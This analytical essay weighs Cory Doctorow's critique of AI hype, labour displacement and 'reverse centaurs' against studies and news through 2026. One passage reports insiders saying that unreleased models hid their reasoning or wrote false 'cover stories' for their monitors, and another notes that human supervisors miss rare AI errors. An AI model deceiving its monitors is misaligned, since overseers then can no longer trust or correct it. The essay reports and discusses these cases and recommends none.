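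This change is smaller than it looks, because Doctorow had written about true believers as early as November 2023. He no longer treats the industry's warnings as "pure" criti-hype, as he did in the strike essay, and in 2026 he added an account of how believers and cynics can work together. He still considers the warnings false and useful to the industry. A day before giving that account, he had called panic about superintelligence "a canonical example" of criti-hype.

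The new account is more believable than the old one but harder to test, because almost anything an executive says is consistent with a company that contains both believers and cynics in unknown proportions. It is more informative to look at who gives the warnings and what they lose by doing so.

### Who warns, and what it costs them

A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. Insurers profit from people's fear of floods, but the risk of flooding is real. Calling a warning criti-hype cannot show that it is false, because the word applies only if the company's claims are inflated. Doctorow has to show that they are inflated with separate arguments, like the one about horses and locomotives.

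A speaker's motives matter most when there is little evidence beyond their word. Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent, so it is reasonable to consider who employs him. The hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, can be judged on more than a speaker's word. They took place in the summer of 2026 during experiments by OpenAI. Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, accepts that they happened and blames OpenAI's negligence.

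Many warnings of AI catastrophe come from people with no AI to sell, which would be surprising if the warnings were mainly advertising. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about how it would affect the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute is far older than ChatGPT. Vinsel's original idea allows for such people, since a critic can help a company without meaning to or being paid for it, but their example seriously weakens the claim that the warnings started as a sales pitch.

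Critics have also proposed broader motives. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees the warnings as a bid for authority by technology "prophets" who claim that only they can protect humanity from what they are building. A company that calls itself the responsible one may well have these motives. But suspecting Hinton of them would mean suspecting any expert who warns about a subject they have spent their life on.

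Nvidia's position also complicates the advertising theory. The company sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so if talk of doom reliably attracted investment, few companies would have more reason to encourage it. Yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that the alarm over AI and hacking was partly a sales pitch. He urged the industry to go "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero only weeks after saying that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

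Doctorow is probably right that Huang was protecting chip sales. This fits the moratorium argument, since the AI companies might gain from a truce that would reduce their supplier's sales. But it also means that the warnings had come to threaten a very large business, whereas advertising is meant to help sales. And if Amodei's financial interest is a reason to discount his fear, Huang's is an equally good reason to discount his estimate of zero.

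The strongest evidence that the warnings are sincere comes from inside the companies. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several said their bosses had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

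It is hard to see why a marketing department would want staff to call management greedy, or to tell business customers that the next product may deceive them. A cynic could still find an advertisement in Mills's report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, since that would appeal to investors. Mills also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and the company pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. The delay is stronger evidence than the statement because delays cost money. If the companies keep delaying profitable models while their rivals release theirs, the advertising theory will become very difficult to defend.

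Three years earlier, the OpenAI board had put the company's value at risk by firing Altman. Directors who regarded OpenAI's safety mission as marketing would hardly have done this. But they seem to have acted mainly because they distrusted Altman, so the firing is weak evidence that they feared a catastrophe. It does show that some of the people in charge cared about something more than they cared about the company's value. The employees' letter demanding the board's resignation fits the view of Doctorow's cynics better, given the money at stake in the share sale, though many of those who signed may simply have wanted Altman back.

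## What does Doctorow say the real fight is about?

Doctorow has described the real fight in two ways. In the November 2023 essay, it is a fight by people worried about AI's present harms against both the doomers and the accelerationists. In an essay from the month before, and in most of his later work on AI, it is a fight by workers against employers and investors. The two overlap, since losing a job to a chatbot is a present harm, but there is little about work in the November essay. Workers appear in it mainly through Molly White's list of ghost labour, biased algorithms and artists' lost rights.

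Ghost labour is the badly paid, mostly invisible work of people who label training data or filter out violent material. An algorithm is biased if it treats some groups worse than others, often because it learned from records of past discrimination. Artists complain that companies train models on their work without permission and then sell a cheap substitute. Doctorow calls the people who work on these harms the AI ethics side. White's essay in Citation Needed names four of them: Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender.

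Doctorow shares their concerns and adds the effect of data centres on the climate. He says he has these priorities because he is a materialist, and so cares more about "the material lives of people today" than about hypothetical self-aware software. But a materialist could also worry about being killed by a superintelligence, so his priorities depend on his belief that one isn't coming.

### People as instruments

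Doctorow writes on Pluralistic that good and bad uses of AI differ in how they treat people. He says some projects treat everyone as worthy of respect, while OpenAI and its competitors treat people "as instruments", for profit in the short term and for building a superintelligence in the very long term. He quotes Granny Weatherwax, a witch in Terry Pratchett's novels, who says that sin is "when you treat people like things". Immanuel Kant's similar rule forbids treating people *merely* as a means. Doctorow's rule needs the same qualifier, because anyone who hires a plumber to fix a tap uses the plumber as a means.

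Doctorow's example of bad use is the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The company expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said its system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings.

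Cigna had adopted the system more than a decade earlier, and it was not an LLM. It checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for each illness. If a claim didn't match, the computer marked it for denial and a doctor signed the denial. This is a good example of a company treating patients as things, and it shows that a machine can do this kind of harm with very little intelligence, but it has nothing to do with OpenAI.

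The main example of good use comes from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a small nonprofit that Doctorow donates to. It was helping the Innocence Project New Orleans search the files of wrongly convicted people for the names and roles of the police officers involved. In *Using large language models for structured information extraction*, Ayyub Ibrahim and Tarak Shah describe first trying a simple program that looked for titles such as "detective" followed by a name. It found 52 percent of the officers in police reports and 43 percent in court transcripts. They then had an LLM read the most relevant passages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed names more than false alarms, the LLM scored 0.86 on police reports and 0.81 on transcripts, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the simple program. They cared more about missed names because they could check false alarms against a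 database of police misconduct but had no way to recover an officer who was missed.

Doctorow calls this "a key step to freeing innocent people from prison", which was still a hope when he wrote. Ibrahim and Shah planned to look for the same officers in other possible wrongful convictions. Fifteen months later, HRDAG reported in *How Structuring Data Unburies Critical Louisiana Police Misconduct Data* (2025) that they had prepared the files for merging into the misconduct database.

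Doctorow contrasts HRDAG with OpenAI, but HRDAG was a customer of OpenAI and used its LLM, so his distinction cannot be between good and bad models. It works better as a distinction between uses, which also fits the other example he approves of. Ben Goldacre, a medical researcher at Oxford, argues that scientists can study the records of National Health Service patients while protecting their privacy. An insurer could analyse similar records to find reasons not to pay claims.

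### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

White and Doctorow both say talk of superintelligence draws attention away from these harms. White wrote that once people believe AI might turn everyone into paperclips tomorrow, "it's easy to distract people" from what it does today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

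They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read the headlines and opening paragraphs of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

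The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third, whereas distraction should have lowered them. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for testing so many, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

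This is good evidence against White's claim as she worded it. People can worry about two things at once, and reading about one for a few minutes doesn't make them forget the other. Talking about extinction may even fail to mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not produced sustained action, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

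Doctorow's complaint is harder to test this way. He says that believers in superintelligence and their critics "keep dragging us away" from a serious debate about automation, and public debate has limited room in a way that a person's capacity for worry does not. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Evidence of distraction there would have to show that coverage of present harms, or money for work on them, fell as talk of catastrophe rose, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. Doctorow offers no such evidence, and his own essay spends most of its length on superintelligence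 and only one clause on Cigna.

### What the writers won

Doctorow gave his other account of the fight in an October 2023 essay on the Hollywood writers' strike, where he wrote that "the true message of AI" is that "it can shift value from workers to owners". He was describing AI companies' pitch to employers, who would fire staff and pass their salaries on to shareholders.

The strike mattered to him because the writers had blocked that transfer without banning AI. Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the terms. The contract does not recognise AI as a writer. A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI. It cannot require the writer to use AI, but the writer may choose to with the studio's consent. Most importantly, a writer hired to fix an AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer, with the pay and credit that go with that.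 Otherwise, a studio could generate a bad screenplay and hire someone to fix it at the lower rate paid for rewrites.

Doctorow concluded that studios would now have no reason to spend millions on AI licences. He thought AI companies could not survive without such licences, because people paying a few dollars a month for their own amusement would never cover the cost of running the models.

Guild members approved a successor to the 2023 contract in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026), and the new contract runs until May 2030. Screen Daily reports that it keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to notify the guild if they license writers' work for training AI. But AI companies did not run out of money, and two years after the strike Doctorow described hundreds of billions of dollars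 of investment in AI.

He has since given two reasons why. He had expected other workers to copy the writers, but in December 2025 he pointed out that the writers could bargain with all the studios at once, which US law has barred most workers from doing with their employers since the late 1940s. He also joked that all commercial illustrators together earn less than OpenAI spends on kombucha at one of its cafeterias. If replacing illustrators would save too little to matter to AI companies, the same is probably true of screenwriters. The strike could show other workers what to ask for, but it was never likely to cost the industry much.

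### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Doctorow's December 2025 speech, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, sets out the argument of his June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. In automation theory, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like someone driving a car, and a reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine. Doctorow's example is an Amazon delivery driver, monitored by cameras that deduct points when the driver looks the wrong way. The driver is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door, and the van sets the driver's pace.

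The same technology can produce either. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, from September 2025, Doctorow describes a freelance writer whose name appeared on a summer reading list full of books that a chatbot had invented. The freelancer had produced almost all of a 64-page supplement, a job that would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers, and could not have checked it all. Doctorow, also a freelance writer, had decided for himself how to use AI. He used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts so that he could find a quotation, then listened to the passage to make sure it was right.

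Doctorow thinks investors are paying for reverse centaurs. He had already used radiology to make this point in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), a column that appeared weeks after the OpenAI crisis. A hospital could have its radiologists read every X-ray as carefully as before and look again whenever the AI disagreed. This would catch more tumours, but it would cost more. In the speech, he imagines a salesman proposing instead that the hospital fire nine-tenths of its radiologists and save $20 million a year, with half the savings going to the AI company. The remaining radiologists would approve the machine's diagnoses very quickly and take the blame for its mistakes. Doctorow borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for this role. The term also describes Cigna's doctors well, although the machine they worked with was little more than a list.

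People in this position make poor supervisors. Doctorow points to airport screeners, who are very good at spotting water bottles because they see them all day, but miss the guns and bombs that government testers smuggle past them. If that is right, a better AI is harder to supervise because its mistakes are rarer. This should also worry people who fear a catastrophe, since many plans for controlling powerful AI rely on humans checking its work. A sympathetic review on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, though it rejects his cynicism about that field.

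### If AI can't do the job, why would workers lose?

Doctorow told his audience in Seattle that "AI can't do your job", but that a salesman can convince your boss to replace you with it anyway. He gives two reasons why workers can't count on getting their jobs back when an employer loses money on the AI. Most of them will be gone by then and nobody will be able to rehire them, and many employers will accept worse work. In the strike essay he compared AI screenwriters to the automated systems that replaced telephone operators without solving callers' problems. Doctorow (2026) wrote in March that "We used an AI to do this" increasingly means "we don't care if it's done well". He noted that companies had moved their call centres to India and forbidden the staff there to solve customers' problems before replacing them with chatbots that couldn't solve those problems.

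A business owner can profit from replacing a worker with a chatbot that can't do the job. In an invented example, the worker costs $60,000 a year and brings in $100,000, leaving the owner $40,000. The chatbot costs $10,000 but does the work so badly that it brings in only $60,000, leaving the owner $50,000. The business is less productive, customers get worse service and the worker has no job, but value has shifted from the worker to the owner, who is $10,000 better off.

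Replacing a worker with a chatbot stops being profitable if enough customers leave. If the chatbot brought in $45,000, the employer would keep only $35,000 and should have kept the worker. Doctorow's argument is strongest where people cannot switch to a competitor. Many of Cigna's patients have the insurance their employer chose, and someone who needs an answer from an immigration office, another of his examples, has no alternative. The argument is weaker for a restaurant or a software firm whose rivals still employ competent people.

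Suppose instead that the chatbot is as good as the worker. It brings in the full $100,000, and the employer keeps $90,000. The employer now gains $50,000 by firing the worker, up from $10,000, and that gain no longer depends on trapped customers. So the conflict between worker and employer intensifies as AI improves. Doctorow conceded in the speech that if AI could do people's jobs, "this would still be a problem", but he spent only one more sentence on it.

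Doctorow wants workers and the public on the same side, and he told his audience that the way to win over the public is to stress that AI's products will be worse. He admitted that someone worried about cancer might otherwise accept the loss of America's 32,000 radiologists in exchange for cheap scans for everyone. If AI reads scans well, that person has a good argument, and the radiologists lose that person's support.

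### What has happened to jobs

When Doctorow gave the speech, he was close to right about what AI could do. Mazeika and colleagues had introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The blogger Daniel Miessler rejected the speech within days in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* (2025), comparing Doctorow to someone in the 1990s predicting that nobody would use the internet. Thirteen months after the index appeared, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had scored 41.3 percent.

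Freelance projects have a clear brief and an end, unlike much of a salaried job, and the model still failed at more than half of them. An employer who relied on it would need someone to find the failures, and that person would be a reverse centaur if the employer allowed too little time for the work. But it is no longer safe to tell a freelancer that "AI can't do your job". By the time his book came out, Doctorow was putting less weight on whether AI can do your job. The introduction to an interview in Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) gives his view that worrying about this is "a blind alley", though it also repeats that the systems can't do what their salesmen promise.

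Studies of employment in 2026 show less upheaval than either Doctorow or the AI salesmen would lead one to expect. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

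The American and French results fit badly with one of Doctorow's predictions. He said technology bosses would most like to fire senior programmers, because they are expensive and inclined to argue. So far the people most affected seem to be at the start of their careers, and many of them may never have been hired. An employer who stops hiring beginners avoids a strike and bad publicity, and a union contract does little for someone who has not yet joined the union.

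None of these findings settles whether AI shifts value from workers to owners. A radiologist who keeps her job but must approve ten times as many scans still counts as employed, and so does a programmer who spends all day correcting a machine's code. Researchers would have to measure workloads, pay and the quality of the work to find reverse centaurs. They would have to track whether the savings from AI went to wages, prices or profits to test the larger claim.

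### OpenAI's own workers

The OpenAI crisis does not fit neatly into a division between workers and bosses, because nearly all the company's employees sided with their boss. The November essay does not mention this, but Doctorow's later speech offers an explanation. He says that growing technology companies pay important staff in shares, and that senior programmers see themselves as "founders in waiting". OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a price that the firing had put at risk. They were both workers and owners, and that week supporting Altman served their interests as owners. People who label data for AI companies, the ghost workers on White's list, rarely have shares to protect.

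This makes his theory less simple but easier to defend. People's interests depend on how they earn their money and how much control they have over their work, so a well-paid engineer at an AI company may have more in common with an investor than with a call-centre worker. But owning shares did not keep the employees loyal on every subject. By November 2026, many at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that their executives would put profit ahead of safety, and some wanted to stop training new models. These workers were in conflict with their bosses over how to use a technology, as Doctorow had hoped, but they were worried about the catastrophe he considers a distraction.
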